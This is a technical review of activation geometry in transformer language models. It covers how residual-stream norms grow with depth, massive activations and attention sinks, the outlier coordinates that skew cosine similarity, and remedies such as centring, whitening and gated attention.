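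A later experiment on GPT-2 XL let each sublayer read only the outputs of the most recent layers. The loss was almost 9 with the shortest window and approached its normal value of 3.14 as the window widened, falling most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. This fits the idea that old outputs gradually lose importance. However, a 25-layer window removes nothing from the input of the first 25 layers, so widening the window would help somewhat even if old outputs kept their importance.

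In reply to the 2023 finding, one commenter attributed the falling norms in the EleutherAI models to their different tokenizer and output layer. The researchers suggested that a model able to predict an activation's norm could cancel old features after all. They had also argued that exponentially growing weights must be useful because training usually penalizes large weights, but they later added that many training setups exempt LayerNorm's gains, which lets a model enlarge its outputs without being penalized. One reader proposed shrinking the residual stream by a factor of 1.045 at every layer to see whether the growth would disappear.

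To lengthen an activation by 4.5 percent, a perpendicular update must be 30 percent as long as the activation, while an update in the same direction need only be 4.5 percent as long. The outputs measured in GPT-2 XL were far too short for perpendicular updates to explain this growth, so they must have pointed partly along the existing activation.

### How fast norms grow in other models

Growth in activation norms from layer to layer is a property of a single trained model. Earlier research described a different kind of growth, in which a model's weights get larger during training. This weight growth does not determine how activation norms at layer 10 compare with those at layer 40.

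Later work disagrees about the rate. It usually reports the variance of an activation's coordinates, which is the squared norm divided by the number of coordinates when their mean is zero. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes exponential growth in Pre-LN models, and Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, call it sub-exponential. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth:

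$$\sigma^2_{\text{model}} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{in}} + N\,C$$

where $N$ is the number of layers and $C$ is the variance that each layer adds.

The result that variance grows linearly with depth assumes that the outputs of all layers have about the same variance. The norm then grows roughly as the square root of depth, so it doubles between layers 12 and 48. Exponential growth requires later layers to produce larger outputs, as they do in GPT-2 XL. The two results are compatible because they describe models with different weights.

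### What norm growth does to deep layers

Norm growth weakens the effect of deep layers only when their outputs grow more slowly than the activation's norm. In GPT-2 XL, the outputs grew at roughly the same rate as the norm, although those of the attention blocks fell behind after about layer 30.

In many models, layer outputs don't seem to keep up with the growth in norm. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* reports that nearly half the layers in current models are less effective than expected, and attributes this to growing variance. *Mix-LN* (2024) measured the effect using the angle between activations at different layers, in models with 130 million parameters. With Pre-LN, this angle shrank with depth, and removing most of the layers after the first one hardly affected performance. With the older Post-LN design, the early layers were the most alike and layers 9 to 11 were the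 most important. This is good evidence that the placement of normalization affects how much deep layers contribute, at least in small models.

Muhtar and colleagues trained models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers, keeping the other settings fixed. They replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if the loss rose by more than 10 percent. All 12 layers of the smallest model were effective, but only 18 of the 32 layers in the largest were. Another passage in the paper gives the effective share in the smallest model as 75 percent, which would make the decline less steep. The largest model had 2.6 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was only slightly lower (13.47 versus 13.72).

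Muhtar and colleagues also found that as models got deeper, the variance in the last layer rose and deep layers came closer to passing their input through unchanged. Stronger penalties on large weights, longer training texts and designs that activate only part of the network reduced the variance and made more layers effective. These changes affect more than the norm, so the results do not prove that lower variance made the layers more effective.

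LayerNorm Scaling, a direct way to slow the growth of the variance, has given mixed results. It multiplies the normalized input at layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$, which is about 0.18 at layer 32. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* proposed the method and found that it improved the models tested. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested it at 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and found that predictions settled at earlier layers than in ordinary models, which suggests that the later layers were doing less.

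*LayerRoPE* (2026) trained much deeper models. Pre-LN models kept improving with depth up to 256 layers but were worse at 512, while models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. All the methods shared one learning rate, and each had only one run at 512 layers. If norm growth is what stops Pre-LN models from improving with depth, it does so far beyond the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B.

### How much norms vary within a layer

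The usual measure of spread is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean. If norms follow a bell curve with a coefficient of 8 percent, about 95 percent of them lie within 16 percent of the mean. High dimension alone causes some concentration. Random Gaussian vectors with 4,096 independent coordinates have a coefficient of only 1.1 percent.

Aparin and Gaintseva measured the norm of the last prompt token in seven models, using ten text collections ranging from news to computer code. In the Llama and Qwen models, the coefficient was typically 10 to 15 percent in the middle layers and lowest after the last layer. Three quarters of the way through the model, it averaged between 6 and 9 percent. It varied somewhat with the type of text, and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was 5 percent on biomedical questions and 13 percent on news articles.

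Gemma-2-9B was very different. It averaged 53 percent at the same relative depth, ranging from 17 percent on biomedical questions to 88 percent on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's extra normalization of each sublayer's output is the cause. The mechanism is not obvious, because normalizing the outputs makes them more similar in length, which one might expect to even out the norms.

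Measurements of a smaller Gemma model also count against this explanation. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, the steering paper that models each layer as a sphere, reports coefficients of only 5 to 13 percent after the first three layers of Gemma-2-2B, which has the same extra normalization. Aparin and Gaintseva found 51 percent for Gemma-2-9B on the same questions, which came from TruthfulQA, a set that invites common misconceptions. The two models differ in size and training, and the input to the smaller one included an answer as well as the question. The extra normalization evidently does not produce a large spread by itself.

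The steering paper supports its claim that norms "concentrate tightly" with average coefficients between 2.5 and 7.3 percent in its four main models. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, its figures range from 1.7 to 8.0 percent after the first three layers, and Aparin and Gaintseva found 8.2 percent at three quarters of the depth. The two papers therefore hardly disagree about the last token in this model. The picture changes when other tokens are included, as these averages at three quarters of the depth show:

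| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 21% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 9% | 90% | 126% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 13% | 140% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 9% | 16% | 150% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 11% | 479% |

In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt has a far larger norm than the rest, and a few such outliers can dominate the coefficient of variation. If 99 tokens have a norm of exactly 1 and one has a norm of 50, the coefficient is 327 percent. The figures for all prompt tokens can therefore overstate how much ordinary tokens vary. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the spread at each position settled to a much lower level after the first few positions.

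Averaging activations before measuring them can make their norms more uniform. In *Steer-to-Detect*, Liang and Li (2026) develop a detector for machine-written text that represents each text by a single direction. They averaged activations from the last eight layers and the final 20 percent of tokens, and found that the norms of these averages were tightly concentrated in three models. Averaging smooths out differences between tokens, and this selection excludes the start of the text. The result justifies treating these averages as points near a sphere, but it provides little evidence about individual activations.

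The choice of tokens also matters for the steering paper. It measured norms on the last tokens of complete questions and answers, but its method also changes activations while the model generates text. One of its models is the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, for which Aparin and Gaintseva found a coefficient of 90 percent on generated tokens. The method can still work because it restores each activation's own norm, so the norms don't need to be the same across tokens.

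### Distances and steering strengths at different layers

Suppose two activations each have a norm of 100 and are 10 degrees apart, so the distance between them is 17. If both norms grow by a factor of 4.9, as in the middle of GPT-2 XL, and the angle stays the same, the distance becomes 85. A distance threshold chosen at one layer therefore corresponds to a different angle at another. Squared errors grow by a factor of 24, so training a sparse autoencoder on both layers together would mostly optimize for lower error at the later one.

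The same applies to additive steering. To raise an activation's concept score from $c$ to $\gamma$ by adding a multiple of the concept's unit vector, Aparin and Gaintseva derive the coefficient

$$\alpha = r\left(\gamma\,\sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{1-\gamma^2}} \;-\; c\right)$$

where $r$ is the activation's norm. The coefficient is proportional to $r$. Raising the score from 0 to 0.3 takes a coefficient of 31 at norm 100 and 154 at norm 490. Someone who tunes a coefficient at one layer and reuses it at a much later one will therefore usually steer too weakly.

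Within a layer, the spread of norms determines how unevenly a fixed coefficient affects activations. If the average norm is 100 and the coefficient of variation is 8 percent, adding the same vector of length 31 gives activations one standard deviation above and below the average scores of 0.28 and 0.32. With Gemma's 53 percent, the scores would be 0.20 and 0.56. An angular method removes this unevenness in both cases, but it makes far more difference in Gemma. Aparin and Gaintseva also had to search a much wider range for the right additive strength in Gemma, while calibrating rotations was less sensitive to the scale of the norm.

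### Transformers with a fixed norm

Some architectures fix the norm of the activations. nGPT, which researchers at Nvidia introduced in 2024, scales the token embeddings, the vectors in its weight matrices and the activations to length one. It normalizes the activation again after every update, so each layer moves it from one point on the unit sphere to another. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) describes a related design that approximately normalizes the activations at every layer and bounds the size of the weight matrices. This design is meant to eliminate the effect of growing variance, which LayerNorm Scaling only reduces.

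The sphere retraction models of Zhang and colleagues, which rotate activations instead of adding to them, also place all tokens on a single sphere. A normalization step before the first layer gives every token the same learned norm. The models were trained on web text with one random seed, and their validation losses compare as follows:

| Layers | Pre-LN | Best sphere retraction model | GeoNorm |
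|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.071 | 3.086 | 3.185 |
| 24 | 2.976 | 2.822 | 3.088 |
| 36 | 2.866 | 2.832 | 2.958 |

GeoNorm, the earlier method, also keeps the norm constant but did worse than Pre-LN at all three depths. So a fixed norm is not enough to improve a model, and how a method turns each update into a rotation seems to matter too.

Zhang and colleagues also found that training was more stable when they scaled the step at layer $l$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{l}$. In an ordinary Pre-LN model whose layers all add perpendicular vectors of equal size, the angle by which each layer turns the activation shrinks at about the same rate because the norm grows.

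## Massive activations and the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity

The first token of a prompt often has an unusually large norm because two or three of its coordinates are enormous. These coordinates also determine the token's direction, so converting activations to unit vectors does not remove their effect. Ordinary tokens have a milder problem, in which some coordinates are large throughout a text and make unrelated activations look similar.

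### Four numbers in Llama-2-7B

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined every coordinate of every token in Llama-2-7B, which has 4,096 coordinates per token. In a middle layer, the median coordinate had a size of about 0.2, but up to four coordinates were thousands of times larger. These were always coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the first token and of the first full stop or line break. In one example, their sizes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The researchers use "activation" for a single coordinate rather than the whole vector, and they call an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median.

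These values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the larger averaged 2,557 (standard deviation 141) and the other averaged −1,507 (standard deviation 83). Each standard deviation is 5.5 percent of the size of its mean, as expected if the two coordinates rise and fall together. The four sizes above fit this pattern, because 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547 and 802 is 1.68 times 477. If each pair belongs to one token, the two tokens differ more than threefold in norm but point in nearly the same direction.

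RMSNorm therefore maps these tokens to nearly the same point. Suppose the two large coordinates have their average values and all the others have size 1, a generous estimate. With all gains equal to one, RMSNorm turns the large coordinates into 55.1 and −32.5 and shrinks the others to size 0.02. The next sublayer receives almost no information that distinguishes one such token from another.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these values by setting them to zero after layer 2, where they first appear. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 69 to 37 percent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary coordinates did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over other texts left perplexity at 5.47, so the model evidently depends on the values being there but not on how they vary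 from text to text.

This dependence varies between models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models, with the special token that normally marks the start of a text included. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
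| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

They found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, and no reliable way to predict which models would depend on them. Gemma-7B and both Gemma 2 models had massive activations only when the prompt included the start token, so researchers can measure very different norms in the same model depending on whether they include it.

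### How a feed-forward block writes them

Massive activations usually appear in a single step. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through seven Llama and Qwen models. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 writes them into the residual stream, which carries them through the middle layers. The blocks in between typically change these coordinates by only a hundredth or a thousandth of their size. Near the end, another block cancels them by adding similar values with the opposite sign.

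The feed-forward blocks in these models multiply two linear functions of their normalized input $h$:

$$W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\right)$$

The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values close to zero. Where it changes little, the output is roughly quadratic in $h$. For each massive coordinate $k$ in Llama-2-7B, a single direction $s$ accounts for most of the output:

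$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $h$, and the last step holds because $h$ has length $\sqrt{d}$ before the gain. An input with a cosine of 0.5 to $s$ produces 25 times the output of an input with a cosine of 0.1. All the massive coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they appear together, and the constants $\lambda_k$ fix their ratios. The token's enormous norm therefore results from its earlier direction.

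The first token turns toward $s$ because it can attend only to itself, which reduces the attention block to the same linear map for every prompt. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in Llama-2-7B's vocabulary in first position, 99.65 percent developed massive activations, but the same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and line breaks are exceptions because they attend mostly to themselves in many early attention heads, much like the first token.

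Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, challenged one step of this account, the claim that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged at the first token. They compared the vectors before and after SiLU in six models. Only in Llama-2-7B were the two nearly aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 0.23.

They instead traced the massive activations to a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input and called it the gating channel. In Llama-3.2-1B, it is coordinate 894. For one random sequence of five tokens, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. No other coordinate of the first token's input exceeded 2 in absolute value. As the gating channel's value $x$ grows, the block's output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector. In Llama-3.2-1B, that vector is almost exactly one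 column of $W_{\text{down}}$, whose largest entries are at the coordinates where the massive activations appear.

Mao and colleagues then fed the block random vectors. The output contained massive activations when they moved the largest value to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. They found a gating channel in all six models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Its position varies by model (it is 310 in Llama-2-7B), and in three of them its value must be strongly negative. The two accounts are compatible for models in which $s$ lies mostly along one coordinate.

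The normalization layer's gains can also help start the process. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes how the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B suddenly becomes much longer in one early layer. The difference in length first appears in the output of RMSNorm, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it. Since RMSNorm gives all token vectors the same length before applying the gains, the gains must be larger on the coordinates where the first token's vector is large.

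### How massive activations attract attention

An attention head compares the current token's query vector with the key vector of each token it can attend to. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to take a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. Tokens with massive activations are nearly identical after normalization, so their keys are nearly identical too. In many heads, other tokens' queries match these keys better than any other keys, so the tokens with massive activations become attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention whatever the text is about.

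Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention sinks add almost the same vector to every later token. This may be useful when no earlier token is relevant to a head, because the head's attention weights must still sum to one, and putting them on a sink adds only a nearly constant vector.

Mao and colleagues tested the connection by overwriting the gating channel of the first token in Llama-3.2-1B. This token normally received 89 percent of the attention in the next layer, averaged over heads and tokens. Values of −7.5 or lower removed the massive activations and reduced the share to about 46 percent. (Even attention in a ten-token sentence would give the first token 29 percent, because early tokens have few others to attend to.) But the share stayed near 89 percent for all values from −2.5 upward, including zero. A strongly negative value can therefore disable the attention sink, but a large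 positive value is not necessary to maintain it.

Sinks do not require massive activations either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and measured both. The sink ratio in this table indicates how common sinks are across attention heads:

| Version | Perplexity | Largest coordinate | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Pre-LN | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
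| Each sublayer's output also normalized | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |
| No training loss on the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 38,470 | 13.0% |

The third version had the most sinks and the smallest outliers, while the fourth had few sinks and by far the largest outliers. A massive activation is one way to create a sink, and the standard design happens to favour it.

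Activations can be very large even when a model normalizes each sublayer's output. Gemma 3 does this, yet Owen and colleagues report that some of its activation coordinates exceed about 65,500 in magnitude, the limit of the float16 number format.

### Coordinates that are large at every token

Massive activations affect only a few tokens, so they cannot explain why two ordinary tokens often have a high cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found the cause in coordinates that are large throughout a text, which they called rogue dimensions. They studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four models with 768 coordinates each, and split the cosine into one term per coordinate:

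$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

They then averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine was 0.885, and three coordinates supplied 97 percent of it. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average was 0.981, and a single coordinate supplied 99.6 percent of it.

A coordinate with the same large value at every token would raise all cosines without much changing which pairs were most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by removing the top coordinate and comparing the cosines before and after. In layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained only 5 percent of the variance in the old ones, so that one coordinate had largely determined which tokens looked similar. Its influence on the model's output was not as large. In GPT-2 and XLNet, setting the dominant coordinates of the last layer to zero hardly changed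 the predictions.

Sun, Chen and colleagues identified ten such coordinates in Llama-2-7B, none of which was 1415 or 2533. The separation is less clear in other models. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that coordinate 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also consistently large at most other tokens.

They argue that a shared outlier shrinks all the other coordinates during normalization, much as a confidence neuron does. The gains support this explanation. In one model the researchers trained, coordinate 304 was large at all tokens, but its gain was as low as 0.004 in some layers, while most gains were close to 1. In those layers, the outlier increases the number that every coordinate is divided by, but its small gain then nearly removes it from the output.

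### The effect on cosine similarity

Suppose that activations have 4,096 coordinates, nearly all of size 1 with random signs. The cosine between two unrelated activations is then close to zero. If they also share $k$ coordinates of size $M$ with the same signs, it becomes approximately

$$\cos \approx \frac{kM^2}{kM^2 + 4096 - k}$$

If two 4,096-dimensional vectors share two coordinates of 1,000, and their other coordinates are all 1 or −1 and contribute nothing to the dot product, their cosine similarity is $2{,}000{,}000/2{,}004{,}094$, or 0.998. Comparing the first tokens of two different texts is similar. Even if all the ordinary coordinates had opposite signs, the cosine would be 0.996, so differences between the texts can only move it between 0.996 and 1.

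One shared coordinate of 50 gives a cosine similarity of $2{,}500/6{,}595$, or 0.38. This is closer to what happens with ordinary tokens in a model with a shared outlier. A researcher who assumed that unrelated tokens have a cosine similarity of zero would wrongly conclude that many of them are related.

Dividing each vector by its norm does not remove either effect, because cosine similarity already includes that division. In the first example, the two large coordinates of each unit vector are 0.71 and the rest are 0.0007, so the ratio is still 1,000 to 1.

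The gain can make the cosine in the residual stream even more misleading. In the second example, RMSNorm scales the coordinate of 50 to 39 and the others to 0.79 before applying the gain. If the gain is 0.004 for the outlier and 1 for the other coordinates, the sublayer receives 0.16 in the outlier coordinate. The cosine between the sublayer's two inputs is then almost zero, compared with 0.38 in the residual stream.

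### Dropping tokens, centring, standardizing and whitening

The simplest remedy for massive activations is to drop the tokens that have them, which also keeps their huge squared errors out of sparse autoencoder training. Dropping only the first token is not always enough. In Mixtral-8x7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues also found massive activations at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of". In some models, Owen and colleagues found them at less predictable words, including "polished" and "cold". Choosing which tokens to drop by a threshold on coordinate size is therefore safer than using a fixed list of positions.

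Dropping tokens leaves the sphere as it is and does nothing about shared outliers. The other remedies shift or rescale the activations before computing their directions, so they define new spheres. Centring subtracts the mean activation $\mu$. Standardizing also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Whitening goes further and removes the correlations between coordinates by multiplying $x-\mu$ by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. The whitened cosine between two centred activations $a$ and $b$ is

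$$\cos_w(a,b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma^{-1} a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma^{-1} b}}$$

These choices can change which activation counts as the nearest. Take two-dimensional data with mean $(10, 0)$, standard deviations of 2 and 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between the coordinates. Compare $x = (12, 1)$ with $y = (12, 0)$ and $z = (11, 2)$:

| Treatment | Points with equal norm lie on | Cosine of $x$ and $y$ | Cosine of $x$ and $z$ |
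|---|---|---|---|
| None | a sphere around the origin | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Centring | a sphere around the mean | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Standardizing | an ellipsoid along the coordinate axes | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Whitening | a tilted ellipsoid | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The nearest neighbour of $x$ is $y$ under the first two treatments and $z$ under the last two. The angle between $x$ and $y$ ranges from 5 to 72 degrees.

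Centring matters most when the mean is large compared with the differences between tokens. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports an average activation for each vocabulary item in GPT-2 and Gemma 2. In GPT-2's last layer, the centre of these averages was 379 from the origin, and a typical average's distance from the centre was only 0.3 times that. If the deviations from the centre are unrelated and equally long, the cosine between two averages before centring is $1/(1+0.3^2)$, or 0.92. In the early and middle layers, where the ratio was about 0.8, the same formula gives 0.61.

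Massive activations can distort mean-centring. Suppose one token in ten has a value of 1,000 in each of two coordinates. The mean is then about 100 in those coordinates, and subtracting it leaves the other nine tokens with about −100 in both. Two of those nine tokens that had a cosine near 0 before centring can have a cosine of 0.83 after it. This is why it is important to drop tokens with massive activations before computing the mean.

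Subtracting the mean (centring) corrects the cosine for a constant offset. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that no other correction is needed, but some shared outliers also vary strongly between tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the remedies by how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Centring helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still determined which pairs looked similar. Standardizing was the most reliable remedy and improved the match in almost every layer of all four models.

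The objection to standardizing in *Ablating Archetypes* is that the coordinate axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. If the whole stream were rotated and the weights adjusted to match, the model would compute the same function, but the cosines after standardizing would be different. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried this kind of rotation in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In an ordinary model with 200 million parameters, the outliers lay along individual coordinates, and a random rotation of the activations spread them out. Models trained with a random rotation between the residual stream and the sublayers performed equally well and had no such outliers in the stream.

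Elhage and colleagues suspect, but did not prove, that the outliers line up with the axes because of Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately. Standardizing works well on ordinary models because training puts the outliers on the axes, so it would probably do much less for a rotated model.

Whitening avoids this problem, since rotating the activations leaves the whitened cosine unchanged. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports that whitening reduced the average cosine in GPT-2 from 0.997 to nearly zero, with similar results for six other models. This is weak evidence for whitening in particular, because centring alone usually brings the average close to zero. Whitening also amplifies activations along the directions in which they vary least, which may contain mostly noise.

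It also needs a lot of data. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimates each layer's covariance from 600 activations and adds 0.001 to every variance so that the matrix has an inverse. But 600 activations can vary in at most 599 independent directions around their mean, so in a model with thousands of coordinates, the added constant alone sets the weight of most directions.

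RMSNorm divides by the distance from the origin, not from the mean activation, so none of these new spheres is the one the model uses. To compare what a sublayer receives, one should measure angles after its normalization layer, with the gain included. Centring is a better first step for studying how tokens differ, and standardizing can follow if a few coordinates still dominate.

### Gated attention and other recent designs

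If sinks serve to let a head contribute nothing, a more direct way of doing so should make them unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output of each attention head by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. When these numbers are close to 0, the head contributes almost nothing. In a model with 15 billion parameters, gating reduced the largest coordinate, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 94, and the share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76.

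Gating the value vectors instead reduced the largest coordinate to 125 but left 29.7 percent of the attention on the first token. This is further evidence that sinks can exist without massive activations.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues found no massive activations in Qwen3-Next, a later Alibaba model that uses gated attention. Its largest coordinate was only 38.5. They also found none in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, which gives each attention head a learned sink so that no real token has to serve as one. Earlier tests of a similar idea had mixed results. Sun, Chen and colleagues eliminated massive activations from GPT-2 by adding a learned key and value to each head, but when Owen and colleagues tried this in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the largest coordinate rose from 1,416 to 1,512.

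Both Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS still have coordinates that are large at every token, such as coordinate 1572 in Qwen3-Next. Gated attention therefore solves the problem of the first token, but cosines between ordinary tokens may still need correcting. To reduce the coordinates that are large at every token too, Qiu, Huang and colleagues added a second gate after every normalization layer. In a 2-billion-parameter model that already had gated attention, this lowered the largest coordinate from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model, the coordinate that had been large at every token no longer stood out.

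Removing outliers without providing a substitute can harm training. When Qiu, Huang and colleagues limited the size of coordinates to 100, training failed unless the model had gated attention. They also replaced normalization with a bounded function of each coordinate, which raised the loss from 1.96 to 2.22. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw no such increase from a similar replacement, so the effect seems to depend on the details of training.

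Newer designs do not always have smaller outliers. DeepSeek-V3 has both massive activations and shared outliers. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) examines an architecture that combines the outputs of earlier layers with learned, attention-like weights instead of adding them. That architecture had stronger sinks and larger outliers than a standard transformer.

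## Fitting spherical distributions to the residual stream

Activations share a mean direction and vary around it more along some axes than others. A probability distribution over directions can summarize this pattern, and a good test of the distribution is whether it predicts measurements that were not used to fit it. Mudarisov and colleagues tested five such distributions this way on six language models.

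### Competitors for the final activation

They ran 1,024 passages of 256 tokens each through two sizes of Gemma, two of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and recorded the last token's activation after every layer. A passage's endpoint is its activation after the last layer, just before the final normalization. At a given layer, a passage's competitors are the other passages' endpoints that are closer to its current activation than its own endpoint is.

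"Closer" can mean a smaller Euclidean distance or a higher cosine similarity. Suppose the current activation is $(2, 0)$, its own endpoint is $(8, 2)$ and an alternative is $(3, 2)$. The alternative is a competitor by distance, since it is 2.2 away and the endpoint is 6.3 away, but not by cosine, since its cosine similarity is 0.83 and the endpoint's is 0.97. Euclidean competitors lie inside a ball centered on the current activation, with the endpoint on its surface, while cosine competitors lie in a cap of directions around the current one.

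After the first layer, the activation was closer to its own endpoint than to the average alternative in all six models, by both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Many individual alternatives, or competitors, were closer still. By Euclidean distance, five of the models had hundreds of competitors over much of their depth. Sharing the same last input token explains part of the early similarity. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36 percent of the alternatives that ended in the same token were competitors by cosine similarity at the first layer, compared with 6 percent of those that ended in a different token.

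The number of cosine competitors often fell earlier than the number of Euclidean ones. New cosine competitors also appeared at layers where the average number was falling, so some activations must have curved or doubled back on the way to their endpoints. To see why, let $u_i$ be the direction of the endpoint of an activation $x$, and $u_j$ the direction of an alternative endpoint. The alternative stays out of the cosine set as long as $x \cdot (u_i - u_j)$ is not negative. Along a straight path to the endpoint, this quantity changes linearly and cannot be negative at the end, so once an alternative is outside the set, it stays outside.

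A competitor is only the endpoint of another passage, so its disappearance does not show that the model considered and rejected a candidate. The number of competitors also reaches zero at the last layer by construction. Endpoints are still loosely related to predictions. The less probable a next token was for a passage, the greater the cosine distance to the endpoints of passages that predicted that token. This trend held in all six models, but with Euclidean distance it was significant in only four, which fits the role of the final normalization layer in removing the norm before the model makes its prediction. The correlation between the cosine distance of two endpoints and the divergence of their predictions ranged from 0.25 in Mistral-7B to 0.63 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

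### Turning toward the endpoint at a constant distance

An activation can turn toward its endpoint without getting any closer to it, and this is roughly what happens in the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Let $s$ be the activation's norm divided by the endpoint's norm $R$, and $c$ the cosine between them. The squared distance, in units of $R^2$, is $s^2 + 1 - 2sc$. This equals 1 whenever $s = 2c$, so the distance stays at $R$ as $c$ rises if $s$ remains equal to $2c$.

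The number of competitors can collapse along such a path. Suppose that 1,023 alternatives have norm $R$ and directions scattered evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions:

| Cosine $c$ | Norm ratio $s = 2c$ | Distance to own endpoint | Distance to a perpendicular alternative | Expected competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 320 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 160 |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 23 |
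| 0.30 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1 |

Distances are in units of $R$. The activation turns by only 15 degrees from the first row to the last and gets no closer to its endpoint. It loses its competitors because most alternatives get further away.

The result depends heavily on how the alternatives are spread out. With 4,096 dimensions instead of 100, a cosine of 0.1 would leave almost no competitors, because random directions in that many dimensions rarely have a cosine that high. A distribution fitted to the endpoints therefore implies a specific number of competitors at each layer, which one can compare with the actual number.

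### Five distributions of directions

Mudarisov and colleagues split each endpoint into a norm and a direction. They drew the norms at random from the observed values for all five distributions, so the distributions differed only in their directions.

The simplest distribution is uniform over the sphere and has no parameters to fit. The second is uniform over a cap, a round patch centred on the mean direction, with a width chosen from the data. The third is a single von Mises–Fisher distribution, which falls off smoothly from the mean direction. The fourth is a mixture of up to 64 of these, all with the same concentration $\kappa$. Its components come from grouping the endpoints with spherical k-means.

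The fifth distribution is a projected normal, made by normalizing Gaussian vectors. A full covariance matrix for Llama-3-8B would have about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate from 1,024 endpoints. The fitted version has separate variances for the $k$ axes along which the directions vary most and one shared variance for all the others. For Llama-3-8B, the best value of $k$ was 16, which leaves about 70,000 numbers to estimate.

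### Estimating the concentration

The mean resultant length $\bar{R}$, the length of the average unit vector, determines $\kappa$. *vMF Sentence LDA* (2026), a topic model for sentence embeddings, uses the exact relation

$$\bar{R} = \frac{I_{d/2}(\kappa)}{I_{d/2-1}(\kappa)}$$

where $I$ is a modified Bessel function. No simple formula solves this for $\kappa$, so Mudarisov and colleagues use an approximation that Banerjee and colleagues published in 2005:

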